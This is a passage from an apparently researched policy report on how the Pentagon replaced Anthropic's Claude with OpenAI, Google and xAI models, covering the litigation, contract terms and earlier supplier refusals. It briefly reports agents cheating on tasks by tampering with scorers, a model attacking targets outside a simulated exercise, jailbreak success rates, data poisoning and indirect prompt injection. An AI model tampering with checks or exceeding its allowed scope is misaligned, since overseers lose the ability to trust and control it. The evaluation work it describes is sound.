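Installing the new models took much longer than signing the contracts. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Scientific American reported that technicians had to remove Claude from each system separately, and that any replacement had to pass strict security reviews before it could run on a classified system. Grok and ChatGPT did not join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil until August 31, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok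 and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

Some users left sooner. A Marine Corps colonel said on March 20 that the Marines would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Maven is Palantir's platform for sorting military intelligence and finding targets.

Elsewhere, Claude remained in use during the phase-out. It was still part of Maven as the system helped identify and rank targets in Iran, according to Washington Post sources cited in McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Anthropic's two limits did not rule out this use as long as humans made the decisions.

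The phase-out also meant that Anthropic's refusal did not leave the Pentagon without a model, because the Pentagon kept Anthropic as a supplier until the new ones were ready. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, and Amodei had already offered to help with a transition.

### How far Claude has been removed

On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the transition was complete and the rest would be done by the end of the month. He said all the Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago". The Pentagon has since confirmed that it no longer uses Anthropic's products, according to a BBC report summarized in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026). But the BBC's sources said the military had used Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran. This seems to conflict with Michael's account unless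 the Iran work ran outside Maven. Either way, the Pentagon missed its own deadline by about a month.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on October 11 that the Pentagon had replaced Claude and that the change had "no operational impact" (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He said the Pentagon now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

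The quality of the replacements is less clear. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. He and Sankar both had reason to describe the switch as painless. A former defense official told the BBC that such systems are not plug-and-play and that removing one is painful. Another official, who pays for Claude at home, told Vincent that 20 minutes of using it there could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems. But that official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which didn't let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

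On the Pentagon's account, the replacement rate for Claude's classified work ended up close to 1. Hegseth was right that he had other vendors to choose from. But the rate covers all of that work, most of which was never in dispute. It doesn't show whether anyone has used the new models for the surveillance or autonomous weapons that Anthropic refused to support, and the harm depends on those uses.

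The next replacement will probably be quicker. Michael said his first priority was to have several models, because the leading developer changes so often. Sankar said that people who build applications on Palantir's platform now choose which models to use. With several approved models, another developer's refusal would disrupt the Pentagon much less than Anthropic's did. Permissive developers should also be easier to replace, which reduces the risk that the Pentagon becomes as dependent on one of them as it was on Anthropic.

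### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued twice on March 9, because Hegseth had designated it under two different laws.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | US District Court for the Northern District of California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of Title 10, on purchases for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
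| First ruling | March 26: blocked the designation and both February 27 orders | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the government, 2-1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin began with the law's text, which defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. But Anthropic could not access a model once it was deployed, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government's remaining argument was that the Pentagon could no longer trust the company.

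In his memo, Michael attributed much of this distrust to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it. She also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. The law allows a designation only if no milder measure will do, but the record did not show which milder measures the Pentagon had considered.

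Lin objected to the penalties but wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her March injunction had also left it free to switch to other developers. So even a complete legal victory for Anthropic would not have brought back its military work.

In the D.C. Circuit, by contrast, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a danger to its systems. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing operation overseas. The majority held that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance such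 risks.

Lin had considered similar incidents and drawn the opposite conclusion. She found no sign that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention saw malice in the refusals it encountered in 2025, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved them. In another incident, an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

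The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, it argued that the armed forces have a problem if a company can withhold a critical technology or attach conditions to it, whatever the company intends. That is a good reason for an army to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to ban contractors from dealing with the company on work unrelated to defense.

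Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In her view, the law's history concerned hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse based this on three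 major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The designation under the 2018 law stands for now.

### Who left whom?

The selection effect can occur because a strict developer turns a customer away or because the customer rejects the developer's terms. This case was partly both. Anthropic refused to sell Claude for two uses but wanted to keep supplying it for everything else. The Pentagon refused to buy it for anything unless those two uses were included. All the work moved elsewhere as a result, even though the disagreement was over a narrow set of uses.

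The two courts disagree about what caused the break, which affects how useful the case is as evidence about selection. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential. If so, the case is a clear example of a sensitive customer leaving a strict developer because of its restrictions.

Lin's findings suggest another explanation, that the Pentagon might have accepted some limits if Anthropic had kept quiet. The Pentagon had accepted stricter limits for two years, and nobody in the record called Anthropic a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. Lin thought it plausible that officials would have quietly made a deal after punishing the company. The government also told her it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. She took this as a concession that signing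 would not have prevented the designation.

There is strong evidence that the contract term started the break. Officials demanded that the contract allow all lawful uses in fall 2025, months before the public quarrel, and Hegseth made that term the subject of his ultimatum. But the term doesn't explain why the government went on to ban contractors from doing business with Anthropic, because an ordinary customer that dislikes a seller's conditions doesn't try to stop others from buying from that seller.

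### Punishment beyond the contract

The penalties that followed may matter more to other developers than the lost contract. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of orders could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients. It also expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue in 2026. Even a loss of $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of the July 2025 agreement. A developer that valued its limits at $500 million would give up a $200 million contract to keep them, but not if refusing also cost it $2 billion in other sales.

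Anthropic made these estimates for a lawsuit in which it had reason to stress the damage. The D.C. Circuit gave the harm less weight in April, describing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic quickly lost some business. A partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Defense contractors began to review their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. The district court found that its March injunction had limited the immediate damage, so the early losses don't reliably indicate how much Anthropic will lose in the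 end.

According to Constantin, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June, and developers in India lost access to them overnight. This makes it harder to estimate how the refusal affected Anthropic's sales, because any later fall could be partly due to the suspension.

OpenAI's clearest gains were inside the government. It won classified work soon after Anthropic lost its place, and ChatGPT later became available in both Maven and GenAI.mil. These gains were not all due to Anthropic's refusal, because the Pentagon had its own reasons to want several suppliers. The deal also drew criticism. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei, who runs a direct competitor, called OpenAI's promised safeguards "safety theater".

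The penalties could deter other developers from setting any limits. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling increased uncertainty for contractors. Anthropic also warned in its petition that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

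Fear of this kind would weaken the selection effect, but only by encouraging a race to the bottom. It is hard to show that this has happened. Google signed its Pentagon deal after the designation, but it had already dropped most of its pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025. The January memorandum would also have required permissive terms even if Hegseth had punished no one.

### The government came back for Mythos

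On April 7, less than six weeks after the president's order, Anthropic announced that it would make a new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity work. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to press reports from around that time, cited by the district court, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos. The National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to deploy it.

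The NSA is part of the Department of Defense and one of the most sensitive customers an AI developer can have. It reportedly used Mythos while the designation under the 2018 law was still in force. Lin thought this made little sense if officials saw Anthropic as a saboteur.

The timing also fits poorly with the selection effect, because the government turned to Anthropic, the strict developer, weeks after expelling it. The agencies may have found no good substitute for Mythos. Presumably it also helped that defensive cybersecurity required neither autonomous weapons nor mass surveillance, the two uses Anthropic restricted.

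The limits did not interfere with most of Claude's classified work either, but the Pentagon moved that work anyway. The difference may be that other companies could do it. If so, a strict developer keeps sensitive customers only while it offers something its rivals can't match, and it has to maintain that advantage with each new model.

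## Were the developers that replaced Anthropic less careful?

The claim that refused work goes to less careful developers looks fairly strong for xAI and doubtful for OpenAI. xAI won access to classified work after officials at several agencies had warned about its model, Grok. OpenAI accepted looser contract wording than Anthropic, but says it kept technical controls that Anthropic never had on the Pentagon's networks. Google reportedly gave up more control than OpenAI did, but it also withdrew from a drone project that OpenAI and xAI joined.

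### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

When OpenAI published parts of its agreement on February 28, it listed three red lines that are broader than the contract language: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

The first clause lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. Anthropic had refused this standard. Judged by this clause alone, OpenAI would count as a permissive developer.

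The weapons clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it applies only where another rule already requires human control. The main rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which the contract also cites for its testing requirements. The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* points out that the directive calls only for "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) notes that a public promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, closely matched existing Pentagon policy.

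Human approval can also mean little in practice. Hashim (2026) reported in *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Google, Amazon, and OpenAI Raising Privacy Fears* that experts had warned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. Anthropic's limit had the same weakness because it also relied on human decisions.

The clause on high-stakes decisions works like the one on weapons. The system may not take over decisions that require a human's approval "under the same authorities". If no law or policy requires a human to approve a decision, the clause doesn't stop the Pentagon from automating it.

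For intelligence work, the contract requires the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, two surveillance and security statutes, a presidential order and its own directives, all of which the Pentagon already had to obey. The contract also bans "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only "as consistent with these authorities". It allows use in domestic policing to the extent that the law does, including the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops in law enforcement. The terms as first published did not explicitly ban analyzing data about Americans that the government had bought, the use that worried Amodei most.

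OpenAI announced an amendment on March 2 that closed much of this gap. It bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, explicitly including deliberate tracking through purchased personal data. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services. The label "permissive" fits OpenAI only partly, because it now refuses at least one use that may be legal, which is tracking Americans by buying and analyzing their data.

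The amendment still bans only deliberate surveillance, so it may not cover the unintended collection that Amodei had warned about. In another respect, OpenAI's amendment is broader than Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance, because it sets no minimum scale and could apply to the tracking of a single person.

OpenAI also says that later changes in the law can't loosen the contract, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". But the published text gives a version date only for the weapons directive (January 25, 2023). The rest of the claim depends on OpenAI's reading or on terms it hasn't published.

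OpenAI's staff denied that they had left themselves loopholes. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, argued that critics can't distrust the government's reading of laws and contracts while believing that Anthropic's contractual limits would have held. The Decoder replied that Anthropic wanted explicit bans because they leave less room for interpretation. Explicit bans are an advantage if officials read contracts in their own favor but still try to obey them. If officials are willing to break a contract in secret, Mulligan is right that better wording won't help, and the developer needs a technical way to stop them.

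### What OpenAI can control

OpenAI mainly defends itself by pointing to its technical safeguards. It argues that other developers weakened their safeguards for national security work and relied mostly on usage policies. OpenAI says it runs and updates its own filters, has full discretion over them, and won't supply models that lack safety training. OpenAI staff with security clearances, including safety researchers, work with the military. If the government breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract.

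The Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so prompts go to a server instead of a copy of the model on a drone or other device in the field. OpenAI argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board. The restriction does make some weapons impractical, but The Decoder objected that a drone with a working connection could get targeting decisions from a server without any human taking part. Bloomberg Government also noted that cloud networks can run automated decision systems, though a commander can cut them off more easily if something goes wrong.

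OpenAI's criticism of usage policies applies to Anthropic's terms, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California called purely contractual and which Anthropic could neither monitor nor enforce. When Amodei was later asked whether his company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Anthropic could hardly have detected a secret breach of its surveillance ban either.

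How strict a developer's terms are is therefore a separate question from how well it can enforce them. Anthropic had firmer bans but almost no power to enforce them, while OpenAI accepted more flexible terms and says it can watch for violations and block them. We can't tell from the contracts alone which arrangement prevents more harm. A filter may catch a request to direct a weapon but miss a surveillance project that a user has broken into harmless-looking steps. A clear contractual ban may stop that project if the officials in charge take contracts seriously.

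Most of the evidence for OpenAI's controls comes from OpenAI. The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, obtained more than 400 pages of Pentagon AI contracts through a separate lawsuit against the government. An OpenAI amendment dated February 27 has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The amendment also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, where they would help military staff install and use the system. OpenAI presents its cleared staff as a safeguard, but part of their job is to make the system more useful to the customer, which could make them reluctant to report that customer.

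In two of the documents, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimize how often its model refused military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision. If so, OpenAI did not promise the Pentagon fewer refusals, which counts in OpenAI's favor.

### The warnings about Grok

The case against xAI is based on warnings from inside the government. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported most of them, citing largely unnamed people. The concerns came before the Pentagon decided to allow Grok in classified settings, according to an extract from the Journal's report in Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026).

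The NSA carried out a classified review of several language models in November 2024. People familiar with it told the Journal that Grok had security problems that other models, including Claude, did not. They said the review discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

A team studying AI at the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, warned senior officials that Grok showed "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that it was too ready to do what users asked when it ran without added protections. The agency had kept Grok off USAi, a site where federal employees try out AI models, largely because of safety concerns.

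During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue any use of Grok. According to the Journal's sources, the office worried about weak safeguards, hard-to-trace training data, and too little red teaming, in which a company attacks its own product to find flaws. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, left in February, partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought. His team had earlier circulated memos about Grok's problems. When the Journal contacted Johnson, he pointed to a farewell post in which he praised his team.

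People who had reviewed Grok for the government also told the Journal that it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data behind a model to change how it behaves. An adversary, rather than the Pentagon, would exploit this weakness, but it could do as much harm on a classified network as a willingness to help with surveillance.

Officials did not address these points in detail. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell called xAI a "national champion" and said the department looked forward to deploying Grok. The General Services Administration said it rigorously evaluates models, including xAI's, and had followed its procedures. Musk and xAI did not respond to the Journal. The only reply attributed to xAI appears in Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk’s Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, a summary of other outlets' coverage. According to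 the summary, xAI told White House chief of staff Susie Wiles when she called that it had a separate platform for government and was working on safety fixes.

Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth on March 15 to ask whether the Pentagon had tested Grok in the usual way and whether it had required fixes for the problems the NSA and the General Services Administration had found. She also asked what would stop Grok from contributing to targeting mistakes.

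Some of the warnings may be out of date. The NSA reviewed Grok more than a year before the Pentagon approved it for classified use, and xAI may have improved the model since. The purchasing agency was warning about Grok without added protections, and a government version might include them. But officials at three agencies raised concerns, and the NSA did so long before the dispute with Anthropic, so they can't all have been trying to defend Claude.

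Analysts told the Journal that the military had relied on Claude more than Grok, partly because many in the industry thought Claude was more reliable. Gregory Allen, who used to work on the Pentagon's AI strategy, said the two were not "peers in performance" on everything the department needed. But xAI had agreed to all lawful uses and Anthropic had not. This contrast is the clearest sign in the case that contract terms outweighed doubts about safety.

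They probably weren't the only reason. xAI had won a Pentagon contract in July 2025, before the dispute, and officials found Grok good at playing the enemy in war games. A customer that wants few refusals may also value the readiness to comply that worried the purchasing agency. But if someone takes over a user's account, a model that complies readily will refuse fewer of the intruder's requests.

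### Google's classified agreement

Google's terms are known mainly from press reports. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* cautioned that the phrase "any lawful government purpose" came from a single anonymous source, although Axios soon cited its own source confirming "all lawful use". The work is sensitive because classified networks handle mission planning and weapons targeting, as Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) noted.

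Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that the contract's language against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons ends with the words "without appropriate human oversight and control". On one reading, this would allow mass surveillance as long as humans oversaw it. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticized the company for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

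If the reports are right, Google's technical safeguards are also weaker than OpenAI's, because Google doesn't keep full control of its safety settings. A filter offers little protection against a customer who can have it loosened, although it may still stop a rogue employee.

Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports, however, that in February Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. According to Bloomberg Government, xAI was competing in the same contest, and OpenAI was on a separate team that would use its models to turn spoken commands into digital instructions. OpenAI said the work was consistent with its usage policy. Google's withdrawal shows that a developer can accept broad terms for its general model and still decline to build a particular weapon system. Such refusals don't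 appear in the contract, so anyone who judges developers by their terms alone would miss them.

The table compares what is publicly known about the four developers' terms for classified work.

| Developer | Limits on paper | Known means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the break | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | Trained refusals, but no view of prompts and no way to block them |
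| OpenAI | No deliberate surveillance of Americans; no autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | Its own filters, access only through the cloud, cleared staff, right to end the contract |
| Google | Reportedly, language against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but no veto | Filters that it adjusts at the government's request |
| xAI | None reported beyond the law | None disclosed |

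The last row may be unfair to xAI. The Intercept found no oversight section in the xAI and Google documents it received, but it was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, which may contain one.

All four companies, Anthropic included, had also signed agreements in 2025 to develop AI for military uses that included "autonomous systems". Under these agreements, they were to help the Pentagon predict the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said companies have a conflict of interest when they judge the risks of their own products.

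### How the models and companies score

Outside tests avoid some of that conflict. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work or crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

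The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, grades companies instead of models. Its most recent grading is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, including their safety plans, governance and openness. The letter grades below come from Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

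| Developer | Model tested by Gray Swan | Runs in which it cheated | Company safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | F |

The Pentagon's replacements for Anthropic include the makers of the best-scoring and worst-scoring models in this table. Neither measure ranks all the permissive developers at the bottom. OpenAI scores better than Anthropic on cheating and slightly worse on company practices, while xAI scores far worse on both.

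Small differences in the cheating results may not mean much. Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios, and its estimate for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, was also 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the gap between that and xAI's 50.9%. Results also vary widely within a company. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, the worst result, so the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of developer.

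Cheating on a task is also different from military misuse. An agent that cheats does something its user didn't want, but in misuse the user wants the harmful result, and a perfectly honest agent might deliver it. The cheating scores are more relevant to Amodei's doubts about the reliability of autonomous weapons.

Gray Swan separately tests how well safeguards resist people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. A single attempt got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, found a similar divide among earlier models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held, but xAI's and Google's could be broken cheaply. These tests come closer to misuse, but they involve uses that every developer forbids, so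 they don't measure whether a model would help an authorized official analyze Americans' location data.

The ranking also changes with the test. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, as an enemy might in a captured document. Faisal reported that Google's newest models were among the strongest against this attack. A version of Nvidia's Nemotron, another of the Pentagon's reported replacements for Claude, was among the weakest.

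OpenAI's low cheating score also needs a caveat. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests that the British government body ran on an earlier version of the model. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, that version attacked targets outside the exercise more often than two older OpenAI models did. The institute had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks. The results show how much can depend on who controls the filters, and OpenAI's and Google's military terms reportedly differ on this point.

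The company grades also partly reflect governance and published plans, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that they don't certify how safely a model behaves in use. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. But they also criticized Anthropic, their top scorer, for "questionable military engagements" and advised it to strengthen its safeguards for military use. They said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, so a developer with a strict military contract evidently isn't always strict elsewhere.

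These scores may not apply to the models on classified networks. Claude Gov differed from the public version of Claude, and xAI says it has a separate government platform. In addition, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon came out in mid-November, after the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, so the models that first took over Claude's work must have been older.

### When the customer can choose among models

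Since the replacements differ so much, the effect on safety depends on which of them gets which work. Suppose Anthropic's contract prevented 30 of every 100 units of harm, and OpenAI would prevent 40, Google 20 and xAI 10. These numbers are invented, but their order roughly follows the evidence. If OpenAI took over all the work, the remaining harm would fall from 70 units to 60. If xAI took it all, the remaining harm would rise to 90. An even split among the three would leave about 77.

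An even split is unlikely, because people who build applications on Palantir's platform can now choose among models. If OpenAI's filters blocked a request, the user could try it on Grok. If users did this with their most dangerous requests, the harm from those requests would approach the level for xAI alone, even if OpenAI handled most of the routine work. The selection effect would then operate within a single customer, without any developer refusing or losing a contract.

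There is no public evidence that this has happened. The Pentagon could prevent it by running one set of filters over every model, or by reserving sensitive tasks for the suppliers with the best safeguards. But since January its policy has been to seek models without limits on lawful military use, so it has little reason to add such limits itself.

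## Who took the work when other suppliers refused military or police customers?

In four earlier cases, military and police customers mostly kept access to what a supplier had refused them. But the work seldom passed directly from a strict supplier to a permissive one. Some customers already had other suppliers, and one weapon became available again only after several years, from a state-owned company. Some of the suppliers in these cases sold cloud storage or weapons rather than AI models, so "strict" here means only that a company refused some lawful work.

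### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven started as a Pentagon program to make software better at recognizing objects in drone footage. Google signed up in September 2017, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Castelino noted in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018) that the technology could also improve the targeting of drone strikes. Google worked through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal. Google executives played the project down as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept (2018) reported that they expected it to bring in $250 million a year.

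In April 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and several resigned over the project. On June 1, Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told employees that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. A week later, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In October, it pulled out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract because it disliked the terms, as Detrick (2018) reported.

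The Pentagon had nine months to replace Google on Maven. Other large technology companies had wanted the work, according to The Intercept (2019). As the contract ran out, Google told employees that an unnamed company would take over and run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud service. Google may therefore have kept supplying computing power to the program after it stopped supplying AI.

Reports differ on who took over Google's Pentagon work. The Next Web (December 2019) relayed a Business Insider story, based on one unnamed source, that Palantir was building AI to analyze drone video for the Pentagon under the internal name "Tron". That project closely matches the work Google had been doing. Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* relayed a later report that Microsoft and Amazon had taken over the work. Both accounts could be true, since the Pentagon can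 split a program among several contractors.

Palantir's later role is much better documented. In 2024, the US Army awarded it a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System, which does far more than label drone footage. The contract shows that the program continued and grew after Google's refusal, but it doesn't prove that Palantir replaced Google in 2019. Maven changed suppliers again in 2026, when the Pentagon replaced Claude.

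Palantir had made no pledge like Google's, so it was formally less constrained. Its co-founder Peter Thiel called Google's withdrawal tantamount to treason. But Google's departure may not have removed any real limit. There is no public evidence that Google had restrained how the Pentagon used the drone analysis, and it wrote its principles only after deciding to leave.

Google also returned to military work. The Pentagon cancelled the $10 billion cloud contract in 2021 after a long legal dispute, and Google won a share of its replacement the next year. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should be ahead. If dropping the pledge was part of a race to the bottom, the competition he described was between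 countries as well as companies.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200, the Israeli military's main electronic spying agency, used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store intercepted phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of a Guardian report, put the collection at up to 8,000 terabytes, held in a Dutch data center. Officers could play back and analyze the calls of an entire population. The Israeli business newspaper Globes described the purpose as fighting terrorism.

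The Guardian revealed the project on August 6, 2025. Microsoft's standard terms ban the mass surveillance of civilians, and on September 25 the company announced that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that the company had searched its own accounts, documents and messages but had not opened any of the stored data, out of respect for its customer's privacy. He thanked The Guardian for information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself. Microsoft, like Anthropic on the Pentagon's closed networks, depended on others to learn that its rule against surveillance had been broken.

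The publicity also alerted Unit 8200, which appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, about seven weeks before Microsoft announced the cutoff. Lawfare reported that Israeli military officials told local news outlets they had backed up the data in time and suffered no damage. The officials had reason to play down the loss, but if they did back up the data, Microsoft ended its own part in the project without depriving the unit of the recordings.

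There is good evidence that the recordings left Microsoft, but none in public that they reached Amazon. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move them to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Amazon did not answer The Guardian's questions about the plan, and said it does not discuss its customers or see what they run on its systems. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, mentions the planned move to a competitor but cites only "public reporting at the time".

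The rest of the military was slower to switch suppliers. Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* said the army had "no easy alternative" because it would have to transfer vast amounts of data, adapt to a new system and retrain its staff. It named Amazon, Google and Oracle as possible replacements. Weeks later, Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* reported that the army still relied largely on Microsoft's servers.

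In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* cited estimates that defense units had recently shifted a sizable share of their cloud systems from Microsoft to its two rivals, Amazon and Google. By those estimates, Microsoft kept mainly simple products such as desktop software. But a month later, Microsoft said it still sold the defense ministry cloud and AI services, including translation.

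Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* pointed out that Microsoft had cut off only Unit 8200, not the army or the ministry as a whole. If other units left because they feared being next, Microsoft, like Anthropic, lost far more work than it had refused. But Israel had been encouraging public bodies to move to Amazon and Google since 2021, so some units might have switched anyway. Those companies had also done such work before; according to Responsible Statecraft, large cloud companies had been serving army units that handle classified information since at least October 2023.

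### A contract that rules out refusal

Amazon and Google won the Israeli government's main cloud contract, the $1.2 billion Project Nimbus, in 2021. Davies and Abraham (2025) described its terms from leaked documents in *Israel demanded Google and Amazon use secret ‘wink’ to sidestep legal orders*. The two companies may not suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if they find that Israel has broken their terms of service. If they suspend or restrict it anyway, they face financial penalties and a lawsuit for breach of contract.

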